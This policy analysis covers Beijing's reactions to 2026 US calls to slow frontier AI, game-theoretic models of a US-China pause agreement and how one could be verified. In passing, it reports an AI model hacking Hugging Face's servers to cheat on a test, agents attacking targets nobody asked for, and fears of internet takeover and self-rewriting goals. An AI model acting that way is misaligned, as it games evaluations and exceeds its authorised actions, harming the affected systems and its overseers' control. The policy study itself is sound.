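Timing sometimes shows whether a chip shortage or something else delayed a model. If Tencent trains its next model soon after it gets enough chips, the shortage was the main reason for the delay. If it still waits, there must be another cause. Comparing Tencent with its competitors also helps, but a chip rule and a ministry's instruction can both reach every developer in the same week. Outsiders can usually see an American rule because Washington publishes it, but a Chinese instruction may never be put in writing.

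## What Beijing says about slowing AI development

Chinese officials have said much in public about slowing AI development, nearly all of it in reply to Americans, though they may never write down what they ask of a company. From July to November 2026, employees and then chief executives of leading US developers proposed ways to slow down, and Chinese ministries, state newspapers and government advisers responded. A founder in Hangzhou or Beijing considering holding back would have had those responses in mind.

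### From an employees' letter to a delayed model

In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other US developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, counts more than 1,300 signatories and says they wanted the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, links the letter to the news a week earlier that an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's servers to cheat on a test.

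On 12 September Amodei published his three-step plan for slowing down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown a swarm of agents attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Under his plan, companies would continue training but take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. According to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, and Musk said Amodei was right.

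In the same essay, Amodei urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China, and to act against smugglers and against Chinese companies' use of computing power in other countries, according to Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The controls are part of his argument for a slowdown. If a Chinese developer trails by six months and the Americans hold their next model back for four, the gap would shrink to two months unless something also slowed the Chinese developer, which the controls are meant to do.

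Amodei and Altman each published another essay on 30 November, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Both said their companies had slowed internal development, and Altman said this had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build it first. He still wanted the US to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

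He also set out five principles for American legislation. Under one, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself. It has also postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January 2027 at the earliest, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Small-scale internal research continues in the meantime. By December, a US developer had publicly postponed a training run, citing safety and security, which no Chinese developer is known to have done.

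### Ministries and state newspapers

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was the most senior Chinese official to write about AI that weekend. In *China Cyberspace*, a magazine under the CAC, he accused "certain countries" of using national security as a pretext to restrict others' access to advanced technology. The Insider, a Russian outlet summarising The Washington Post, reports that he tied the slowdown proposal directly to American export controls. However, the lines it quotes concern only the controls, and Chen's article appeared just a day after Amodei's essay, so he probably wrote it before he could have read the essay.

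Chen also warned that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI had given some countries the ability to find software flaws at scale and carry out complex hacking, which threatened China's critical infrastructure, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A minister with this fear of foreign AI might want American developers to slow down, but he would also have a reason to want Chinese models to catch up quickly.

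Asked on 14 September about Amodei's essay, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests. In the reported remarks, he took no position on whether frontier AI development should slow down.

It is less clear what prompted the commerce ministry's remark about American "technological hegemony in AI". Stan presents it as a comment on the essay, while an NPR report carried by KPBS presents it as a reply to US security agencies, which had accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. The NPR account is more plausible, since a ministry would normally be quicker to answer a government's accusation than a chief executive's blog. If that account is right, the remark was not about slowing AI development.

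China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, called the proposals "self-serving" in an editorial on 14 September. It compared the coordination among Amodei, Altman and Musk to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The editorial also supported cooperation between China and the US wherever neither could manage the consequences alone, and called the planned dialogue on AI safety an opportunity.

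Global Times, a more combative state paper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Its editorial, quoted in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, argued that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI worldwide. In a separate report, the paper interviewed three Chinese researchers. One, Xiang Ligang, said that Amodei admits pacing would need China's cooperation but openly seeks to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

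Xiang's charge is largely accurate. Amodei did ask for both, and he believes a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. But when the state newspapers write of exclusion, they leave out the third step of his plan, in which China takes part. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai had already explained that part of Anthropic's thinking to its readers. It wrote that a pause by a single laboratory would achieve little and that, in Anthropic's scheme, developers in several countries would have to stop together under effective verification. It concluded that both the US and China would have to join.

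President Trump and China's foreign ministry rejected the slowdown on the same Monday, for opposite reasons. Trump called it part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the US, while Global Times called it a plan to keep China behind. Beijing was therefore responding to a company executive's proposal that the US government also rejected.

### Advisers at the Hong Kong forum

In early December, days after the second round of essays, Chinese advisers discussed them at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology hosted the forum with Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore. The fullest English account, Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (2026), relies on the South China Morning Post.

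Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. He said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. He would restrict only systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

Gong Ke, who heads an institute that studies China's AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces, rather than powerful figures with vested interests, to set the pace of AI development. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with steady innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting. The comparison is weaker than it first appears, because aviation regulators test an aircraft type before it carries passengers and can ground a whole fleet after a crash, which is more power than any Chinese or American agency has over a model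 in training.

Xue Lan, the dean of Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, moderated. He thinks recursive self-improvement has already begun, though DonanımHaber reports that he did not favour slowing development in response. He also warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. That makes Gao's rule harder to apply, because a regulator who may restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits has to identify them beforehand. If Xue is right, the regulator would often find out only after training.

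The table separates two objections that headlines about China "rejecting" a slowdown tend to merge.

| Speaker | Objects to slowing in itself? | Objects to protecting a US lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Yixin, minister of state security | No position reported | Yes, to export controls |
| Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry spokesman | No position reported | Implied, in "confrontation" |
| China Daily | No position reported | Yes |
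| Global Times | No position reported | Yes |
| Gao Wen, adviser | Yes, except for systems that could escape their design | Not reported |
| Gong Ke, adviser | Yes, unless evidence or the market requires it | Partly, in "vested interests" |
| Xue Lan, adviser | Prefers other measures | Not reported |

If Washington offered to relax the chip controls, that would remove most of the objection the ministries and newspapers have stated, but not Gao's. The advisers, who have the least authority, went furthest in opposing a slowdown in itself. The officials with more authority objected only to the American lead, so Beijing has not publicly ruled out slowing down on equal terms. Those officials may have avoided the question of an equal slowdown only because a complaint about containment is easier to defend abroad than a wish to go faster.

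Gao's and Amodei's positions are also closer than they appear in headlines. Both men want special limits on AI that changes itself and would let other development continue. Amodei rejects a pause but proposes a waiting period for models that help build their successors. Gao would restrict systems that rewrite their own goals, which is a different and probably narrower category.

### Official warnings about losing control

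Chinese officials have expressed some of the same fears as Amodei, including in statements that MIRI collected. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai, and called open-source AI a "historic opportunity". According to Hajdari, 29 countries signed its founding document, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, but no major Western democracy did. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places. He evidently wants international rules, but prefers a forum that China hosts.

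The most specific official text is the AI Safety Governance Framework, TC260's catalogue of AI risks and ways to handle them. In version 2.0, published in 2025, TC260 sorted risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The level depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. Developers and operators should match their safety measures to the level. Under this scheme, a weaker model that controls hospital equipment could rank above a stronger one that drafts office memos.

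The scheme is poorly suited to recursive self-improvement. A model used only by its developer's own researchers has almost no spread and no public application, so it would score low on two of the three measures, however capable it was. It could score high only on the third, intelligence.

TC260 released version 3.0, drafted under the CAC's guidance, on 14 September 2026, the same day the foreign ministry replied to Amodei. In it, the committee says AI shows a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement" and calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction may exceed what humans can anticipate and control. It also warns that AI could make cyberattacks more sophisticated and easier to scale. The CAC had already warned of loss of control before Amodei's essay appeared, so version 3.0 was not a sudden answer to him. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, headlined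 the CAC's warning on 10 September.

TC260's warning about loss of control is a change from the previous autumn, when CAICT still ranked the risk a medium-to-low priority. But in the reported passages, TC260 urges vigilance without asking any developer to stop, wait or notify anyone before training a larger model.

Version 2.0 of the framework is also non-binding, according to analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025), who say it could preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets the yearly updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence without rushing out more binding rules after those on generative AI. A warning in the framework could still become binding in stages. TC260 could turn it into a test, the test could enter the standard that companies use for filing, and a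 later regulation or the planned AI law could make it compulsory. None of these stages has publicly happened for recursive self-improvement.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The US and Chinese governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Two years passed without another round before Trump and Xi agreed on the new dialogue during Trump's visit to China in May 2026. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements.

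Before the presidents met again in Washington on 24 September, American experts disagreed over what to ask for. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended that the two sides discuss pacing, define urgent safety concerns and share research. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expected Beijing to negotiate in bad faith on safety and argued for a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure on export controls.

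The summit produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a commitment to further dialogue, neither of which limits the pace of development. Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November.

By early December, the status of both the dialogue and the channel was unclear, Kanchwala reports, and Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the November APEC summit in Shenzhen. Officials may have met privately. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* had warned that endorsement by leaders could produce a channel rather than a process, and events in the autumn have so far been consistent with that warning.

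Gong said in Hong Kong that the two sides must still agree on what an AI accident is and which ones to report. That will be difficult, because TC260's emergency guide treats grave violations of socialist core values as serious incidents, and American officials would be unlikely to accept a chatbot's political remarks as a reason to use the channel. A case like the Hugging Face attack ought to qualify on both sides, but it also involves hacking, which the two governments already accuse each other of.

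### How much the statements reveal about policy

The September replies are weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a real offer. Trump had rejected the slowdown, so China could refuse without giving anything up, and agreeing would have meant agreeing with a company rather than a government. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the US restricts China's access to frontier computing, and Chinese officials would probably ask the same about an official proposal.

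Sceptics like McGuire can point out that Beijing keeps bringing up chips, as it did in Geneva, which suggests that it values safety talks mainly as a way to loosen export controls. The CAC's warnings are evidence against the strongest form of this suspicion, because the agency addressed them largely to Chinese developers and standards writers, who cannot lift American export controls. Beijing may well want the chips and also believe in the dangers the CAC describes.

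How much weight a statement deserves depends partly on who makes it. Foreign ministry spokesmen give the government's position to foreigners, usually in stock phrases. State newspapers can be harsher than a ministry because their editorials don't commit anyone to anything. Advisers such as Gao speak more freely, but Geopolitechs judges that academic debate has had limited influence on policy. Framework 3.0 is more informative because officials at the regulator supervised it and its authors will help write later standards. A rule requiring companies to report large training runs, or one on using models to build their successors, would reveal more than any of these statements because it would burden Beijing's own companies.

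### What a Chinese company could safely say

Senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not advocated slowing down as a safety measure, according to Bloomberg reporting in Mint. But CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, notes that DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie have both emphasised safety evaluation and responsible deployment when speaking publicly about artificial general intelligence.

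No published rule forbids executives from calling for a slowdown, and nobody has reported a punishment for doing so. But an executive who endorsed Amodei's plan by name after September would be supporting what Global Times calls a Cold War playbook. A founder who remembers what followed Jack Ma's speech about regulators would probably keep quiet. A company that offered to train more slowly if American companies did the same could face even greater risk, because it would in effect be negotiating on a subject the two governments have reserved for their own dialogue.

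Other statements look safe. A company could support testing, incident reporting or international exchanges, all of which officials or their advisers have endorsed. It could delay a release to fix security flaws, as Zhipu did in August. It could probably also promise to keep humans in charge of research that AI systems carry out, and cite TC260's warning or Gao's remarks as its reason. The silence of Chinese executives on slowing down is therefore poor evidence that none of them wants to. Those who do will tend to talk about testing and reliability instead. A developer in Shanghai could copy Anthropic's 14-day wait and say it was applying the framework, without mentioning Anthropic or a slowdown.

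## How a pause agreement would work with Chinese companies in it

A Shanghai developer that copies Anthropic's waiting period without announcing it has made no commitment and can stop at any time. A pause agreement, by contrast, needs signatures, and it is unclear whose signature would count in China. Political scientists have a model of negotiators who must also satisfy people at home, and with one important change it fits a Chinese company fairly well.

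### The two-level game

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes a national leader sitting at two tables, one with foreign counterparts and the other with the leader's party, government agencies and interest groups. In this two-level game, negotiators first reach a tentative agreement, and the domestic players on each side then accept or reject it. Putnam calls the second step ratification, a term that covers both a US Senate vote and a trade union's refusal to cooperate with an austerity plan. Ratification need not be democratic. The Japanese military, for example, had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930.

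A side's win-set is the range of agreements that its domestic players would accept in a yes-or-no vote. A deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap. Suppose Washington and Beijing were bargaining only over how far Chinese models would trail when a pause ended. If Washington's domestic players insisted on a lead of at least five months and Beijing's would accept trailing by at most three, no deal would be possible. If Washington also offered access to chips, Beijing's players might accept trailing by six months. Any gap between five and six months would then be acceptable to both sides, provided that Washington's players did not object to the chips.

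A government with a large win-set, meaning a wide range of deals it could get approved at home, is more likely to reach an agreement, but the large win-set weakens its bargaining position. If Washington knew that Beijing could accept a six-month pause, it would hold out for six months. Negotiators therefore like to say that their own side would never agree to more, whether or not it is true.

Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national output, the United States promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan promised to aim for 7% growth. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding. Putnam argues that these minorities would probably have lost without the foreign pressure, which would have failed without their support.

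A pause agreement might need similar minorities in both Beijing and Washington. In Beijing the most likely candidates are the CAC and TC260, which have warned about recursive self-improvement, while the planning commission and MIIT are responsible for delivering growth. In Washington, some developers want rules on the pace of development, but the White House rejects such rules. Putnam also criticises models that treat a government as one person with one opinion, and suggests that scholars write "the state, they". A single decision in Beijing may therefore not settle the matter.

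*The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) uses archives on the talks over Vietnam to challenge the model. The model is more useful for working out who could block a deal than for predicting whether one will happen.

### A signature that the state can overrule

In Putnam's model, the government signs an agreement and society ratifies it. If DeepSeek signed a pledge with OpenAI, the company would negotiate and the government, which has authority over it, would ratify. DeepSeek's founder would also have to agree, but he controls the company's votes, so officials would be harder to satisfy.

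Officials also ratify differently from a parliament, because they might never say yes or no. A company could take their silence as consent, sign, and discover a year later that a ministry had changed its mind. Its win-set, the range of agreements officials would accept, would have shrunk after it signed, and an outside partner would have no way to foresee this.

Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a player breaks a promise because it benefits from doing so, from involuntary defection, in which a player wants to keep the promise but somebody at home prevents it. He warns that the two can be hard to tell apart, because a negotiator may present a free choice as a forced one. A Chinese developer that resumed training could hint at pressure from officials, who would seldom confirm or deny it.

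According to Putnam, the governments at Bonn assumed that a leader would keep any promise that was "clear and within his power". A Chinese company can make its promises as clear as anyone else's, but whether it has the power to keep them depends on what it promises. It can probably delay a release for security tests, as Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3 suggests. Nobody knows whether it could stop frontier training for a year.

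### Two companies and a state that can fine them

In a simple model, an American company and a Chinese company can each slow down or race. Each earns 3 if both slow and 2 if both race. If only one races, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. The numbers are arbitrary and show only which outcomes the companies prefer, and by how much. Whatever the other company does, each earns 1 more by racing. So both race and earn 2, although each would have earned 3 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

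The table shows a Chinese company's earnings in four situations, both for a company tempted to race alone and for a cautious one that most prefers a joint slowdown. The Chinese government can change these earnings.

| Chinese company | Both slow | It races alone | Both race | It slows alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted, no state action | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Tempted, state fines racing by 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
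| Cautious, no state action | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cautious, state charges 2 for slowing | 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 |

With a fine of 2 on racing, the tempted company earns more by slowing, whether the American company slows or races. If the American company slows, the tempted company gets 3 for slowing and 2 for racing. If the American company races, the tempted company gets 1 for slowing and 0 for racing. Any fine above 1 would have this effect.

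The American company faces no fine, however, so it races, because it earns 4 by racing alone and only 3 if both companies slow. Beijing's fine would have given the American company the lead, 4 to 1. Officials in Beijing can foresee this, so they have little reason to fine their own companies unless Washington penalizes racing too. If both governments imposed a penalty above 1, both companies would slow and earn 3.

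The cautious company doesn't need the threat of a fine to slow down. It slows whenever it thinks the American company is more likely than not to do the same, and at exactly 50% it expects 2.5 from either choice. But if the state takes 2 off its payoff for slowing, it races whatever the American company does, since racing gets it 3 instead of 2 when the American company slows and 2 instead of −1 when it doesn't. The state could impose this penalty by blocking a stock-market listing, withdrawing subsidies or refusing a trip abroad. To the American company, a company racing under this pressure would look the same as one that chose to cheat.

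The state can therefore use the same power to make companies slow down or to prevent them from doing so. Observers would learn more about a company's own motives from what it does after the state steps back than from what it does under pressure. Without the fine, a company tempted to race would start racing again, while a cautious company would keep slowing for as long as its partner did.

An American company may also be cautious. In the earlier illustration, a Chinese promise had a 72% chance of surviving, which is enough for a cautious American company to slow down. If Beijing left its companies alone only half the time, the chance would fall to 45% and that company would race. A tempted American company would race even if it were certain that the Chinese promise would hold, so better evidence about China would not change its decision.

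### Washington also presses its companies

A Chinese reader could fairly object that the example shows a government with authority over only one of the two companies. According to Stan's summary of a Global Times report on Amodei's first essay, Liu Shaoshan of a Shenzhen research institute argued that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" when people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation. His argument applies to Anthropic as much as to DeepSeek.

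The American government presses its developers in at least three ways. The White House opposes a slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and a joint delay by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could look like a cartel holding back its products. The government also uses its position as a customer. In early 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic sued.

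Some of the differences between the United States and China are of degree. Both governments want their companies to move fast, treat them as national assets, and can penalize a company for being cautious. Washington's dispute with Anthropic, for example, was over the company's restraint. The penalty for slowing down may just be smaller or less certain in the United States than in China.

Other differences between the American and Chinese systems are of kind, not degree. An American company can challenge the government in court and sometimes win. American antitrust law is public, and it restricts agreements among competitors but lets each company slow down alone. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would oppose a planned arrangement. American founders don't need an official's permission to attend a conference in Geneva, while the heads of leading Chinese developers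 reportedly do.

The companies' behaviour in the autumn supports this distinction. Eleven weeks after Trump denounced the slowdown, Amodei and Altman both announced that their companies had slowed internal development. No Chinese developer is known to have publicly done something on AI that Xi Jinping had just denounced. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Xi has not denounced a slowdown.

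The United States can be an unreliable partner too, and in Putnam's examples it is often the side that can't deliver what it promises. Congress refused to ratify a concession that American negotiators had made in the Kennedy Round of trade talks, and in the mid-1980s West Germany doubted that the Reagan administration could cut its budget deficit even if it promised to. The main danger in China is that the state cancels a company's promise, whereas in the US it is that the government makes a promise on behalf of companies it has no legal power to slow, or that the next president drops the promise.

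### How far an American lead could replace an agreement

The US might avoid all these difficulties by slowing down alone for as long as its lead allowed, which depends first on how large the lead is. Epoch AI, comparing models released up to December 2025, found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A newer Epoch estimate, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The same article suggests that tighter chip rules and better defences against distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

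The British government's AI Security Institute measured a shorter gap in cyberattack skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the institute published in the summer of 2026, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. It cautions that the result doesn't apply to other abilities or predict whether open models will repeat the jump that American models made in April 2026.

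Other measures make the gap look very small. Caixin Global (2026) reports Stanford University's estimate that the best Chinese model was 2.7% behind the best American one, and Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives a similar figure from Bloomberg Intelligence. The Bloomberg figure is based on LiveBench, a set of tests on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. When both models get most answers right, the better one has little room to pull ahead. On the broader index cited by Tom's Hardware, the leading American model scored 65 and the leading Chinese model 47. For a pause agreement, it is more useful to measure the gap in months, because it can then be compared with the length of the pause.

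Even the estimates that measure the Chinese lag in months may be too low. Epoch dates models by their public release, and ChinaTalk adds about two months because American companies often keep their best models in-house before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

How long a seven-month US lead would last in a slowdown depends on how fast each side moves. If American progress fell to half its usual speed and Chinese progress continued at full speed, the gap would close by half a month every month and last 14 months. If Chinese progress also fell, to three-quarters of its usual speed, the gap would last 28 months. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore ask what the gap would be during a slowdown. They separate what Chinese companies achieve with their own chips, researchers and data from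 what they take from the US through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. Only the second part would shrink when American companies slowed down, so the gap during a slowdown depends on how large that part is.

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the US has about 16 times China's AI computing power, yet leads by only six and a half months. Chinese companies have found real efficiencies, but it would be surprising if these alone made up for so much missing hardware. As ChinaTalk argued, this makes slowing down alone less risky than it looks. But an error in this estimate would be serious, because outsiders might recognise it only after a Chinese model had caught up.

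Qian doubts that any lead would feel large enough. The usual ways of widening it, she writes, include pushing American AI forward, partly through recursive self-improvement. That would speed up the very thing a pause is meant to slow. She also answers several reasons people give for fearing a Chinese surge:

- On talent, she cites research that followed 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them still worked at American institutions.
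- On electricity, China generates about twice as much as the US, but power can't replace the advanced chips that Chinese companies lack.
- On data, Chinese and American developers train their models largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

Qian's account fits governments better than companies. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run without any Chinese promise, so at least one developer considered the existing lead large enough for a short delay. Officials have been less relaxed about the lead. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, as putting it at six to nine months and concluding that "every month counts". By that reasoning, a longer lead would make officials feel safer but never make them willing to give any of it up. An agreement that also slowed Chinese companies would remove officials' main argument against a pause, which is the strongest reason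 to want one even if the US could pause alone for a year or two.

### Four possible designs

Developers could make a pledge among themselves. The two governments could make parallel pledges, each announcing its own limits without a joint text. A company could sign a deal that its government had consented to in writing. Or the governments could sign a treaty and require companies to carry it out.

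| Design | Who can sign | Who can break it | How a breach would be seen | What punishes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge among companies | Developers | Any developer, or a government that overrules one | Early releases, leaks, outside tests | Bad publicity; rivals resume racing |
| Parallel national pledges | Each government separately | Either government, or a company it fails to restrain | Intelligence, new models, chip purchases | The other government drops its own pledge |
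| Company deal with written state consent | Developers, each with a government office's approval | A developer, or an office that withdraws approval | As for a company pledge, plus the withdrawal itself | Loss of what the deal provided, such as customers or chips |
| Treaty that companies carry out | Governments | A government, or a company that breaks the resulting law | Inspections and chip records | Fines for companies; trade measures or withdrawal against governments |

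A pledge among companies would be the quickest kind of agreement to write and the easiest to break. Signing would risk antitrust trouble for American companies and political trouble for Chinese ones. The Seoul commitments are a poor precedent, since all three Chinese signatories missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework, with no known penalty. A pledge might still work for measures that burden companies little and that Beijing tolerates, such as testing a model's hacking ability before publishing its weights.

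Parallel national pledges already exist on narrower subjects. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons, according to MIRI, and in November 2026 Xi and Trump agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision that uses AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the second agreement would work or be monitored. Neither has publicly defined a "major" operation. Bessent said the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, which may be why it was easy to reach.

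A pledge on the pace of AI development could use language Chinese officials have already used. MIRI quotes China's ambassador to the United Nations telling the Security Council in 2023 that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". Beijing would find it awkward to reject its own words. But a promise to be able to stop is much weaker than a promise to stop, and each government would judge its own compliance. The pledge would at least come from the national government, which can overrule a Chinese company.

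Written state consent deals most directly with the risk that Beijing will overrule a company's commitment. Alongside DeepSeek's promise, a Chinese government office would sign a letter agreeing not to order the company to break the promise, not to penalise it for slowing down, and to let inspectors in. American companies would need a similar letter from the Justice Department on antitrust. If Beijing later changed its mind, it would have to withdraw the letter or openly break it. This would make it possible to tell a forced defection from a voluntary one, which no other design does for a single company.

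The letter's value would depend on which office signed it. The CAC can't bind the planning commission, and a city that owns shares in a developer may ignore both. A letter from a Party commission close to Xi would carry more weight, but a body that senior might see no reason to sign a document about one company. A refusal would still be informative if Beijing had let the company negotiate up to that point. If an office agreed to sign for a release delay but not for a limit on training, outsiders would learn which kind of restraint the state tolerates.

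A treaty would reach every developer in both countries, including those that never wanted to slow down, and would penalize racing on both sides, as the worked example requires. It would also leave the narrowest range of terms that each government could get approved at home. In the US it would need 67 votes in the Senate, where some members would oppose any deal with China. Defining equal treatment would be harder. Under a common cap of 10²⁶ operations per training run, Chinese companies could still make their largest runs five times bigger, while American companies at the frontier could not make theirs any bigger. If each side froze at its current level instead, China would stay behind for as long as the treaty lasted.

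Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect Beijing to reject any deal that keeps China permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual agreement. Such a threat would enlarge what Putnam calls Beijing's win-set, the range of deals it could get accepted at home, by making the absence of a deal more painful. The threat could also shrink that range, since Chinese ministries already describe American proposals as containment, and officials who favoured a pause would find it harder to defend one that looked like surrender. Offering access to chips would avoid that problem, but Washington would have to agree to it, and it tightened its chip rules again in November. Both sides might find it easier to accept a limit on using new models to build their successors than a cap on computing power. The limit would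 apply equally to leader and follower, and Amodei and TC260 have both named recursive self-improvement as a danger.

### What verification would need

A pause agreement is more likely to hold if cheating is discovered quickly. Putnam notes that players who expect to meet again are much less tempted to cheat. Suppose that the two tempted companies agree to slow down, and that each will race permanently once it discovers that the other has cheated. A company that cheats gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 in each period until it is discovered, and 2 instead of 3 afterwards. If discovery takes one period, say three months, neither company gains by cheating as long as it values each period at least half as much as the one before. If discovery takes two periods, it must value each at least 71% as much. A company that expected a few months' lead to be decisive would care little about later periods,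 so inspectors would have to catch it before it gained that lead.

Counting chips is the most practical way to notice a large training run. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, might achieve 40% of that in practice. About 32,000 such chips would need 90 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and a developer with 10,000 hidden chips would need about 290 days. Inspectors enforcing a cap of 10²⁶ could concentrate on large sites and ignore small ones. If the cap were 2×10²⁵, the size of the largest Chinese runs, 6,400 chips could reach it in 90 days, and inspectors would have to find much smaller sites.

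They would also need a reliable starting count of chips. Manufacturers' sales records would cover chips sold legally, but by the earlier estimate, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's domestic AI computing capacity. Only Huawei and Beijing know how many Ascend chips Huawei has delivered, and to whom. Each developer would have to declare its data centres, and inspectors would have to compare those declarations with electricity use and visit sites they chose themselves. American companies would have to open their data centres in return, including the ones they rent to other customers.

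Counting a company's chips gives an upper limit on how much it could train but doesn't reveal what it does train. The same chips also run models for customers, and developers can switch them between the two uses within hours. If an agreement restricted using new models to build their successors, violations would be nearly impossible to see from outside, because a company could commit them on machines it already runs for customers. Checking compliance would require computer logs and people with access to the company's daily work.

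Outside evaluators can already test models that are on the market. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 within days of its release and found it far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking but ahead of GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder. The institutes didn't need Beijing to host them. Such tests could reveal that a company had released a much stronger model than a pause should have allowed, but they can't detect unreleased models, which matter most for recursive self-improvement.

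Evaluators inside the companies could find a breach, but each government would have to admit people it distrusts. Export rules and travel limits would restrict what Chinese staff could tell them. Washington, which accuses Chinese companies of copying American models, would be very unlikely to let an evaluator appointed by Beijing work inside Anthropic. Both governments might accept evaluators from a third country if they could report a breach without taking the companies' methods with them. The two governments would have to agree beforehand on what the report could contain, including whether it could name the company.
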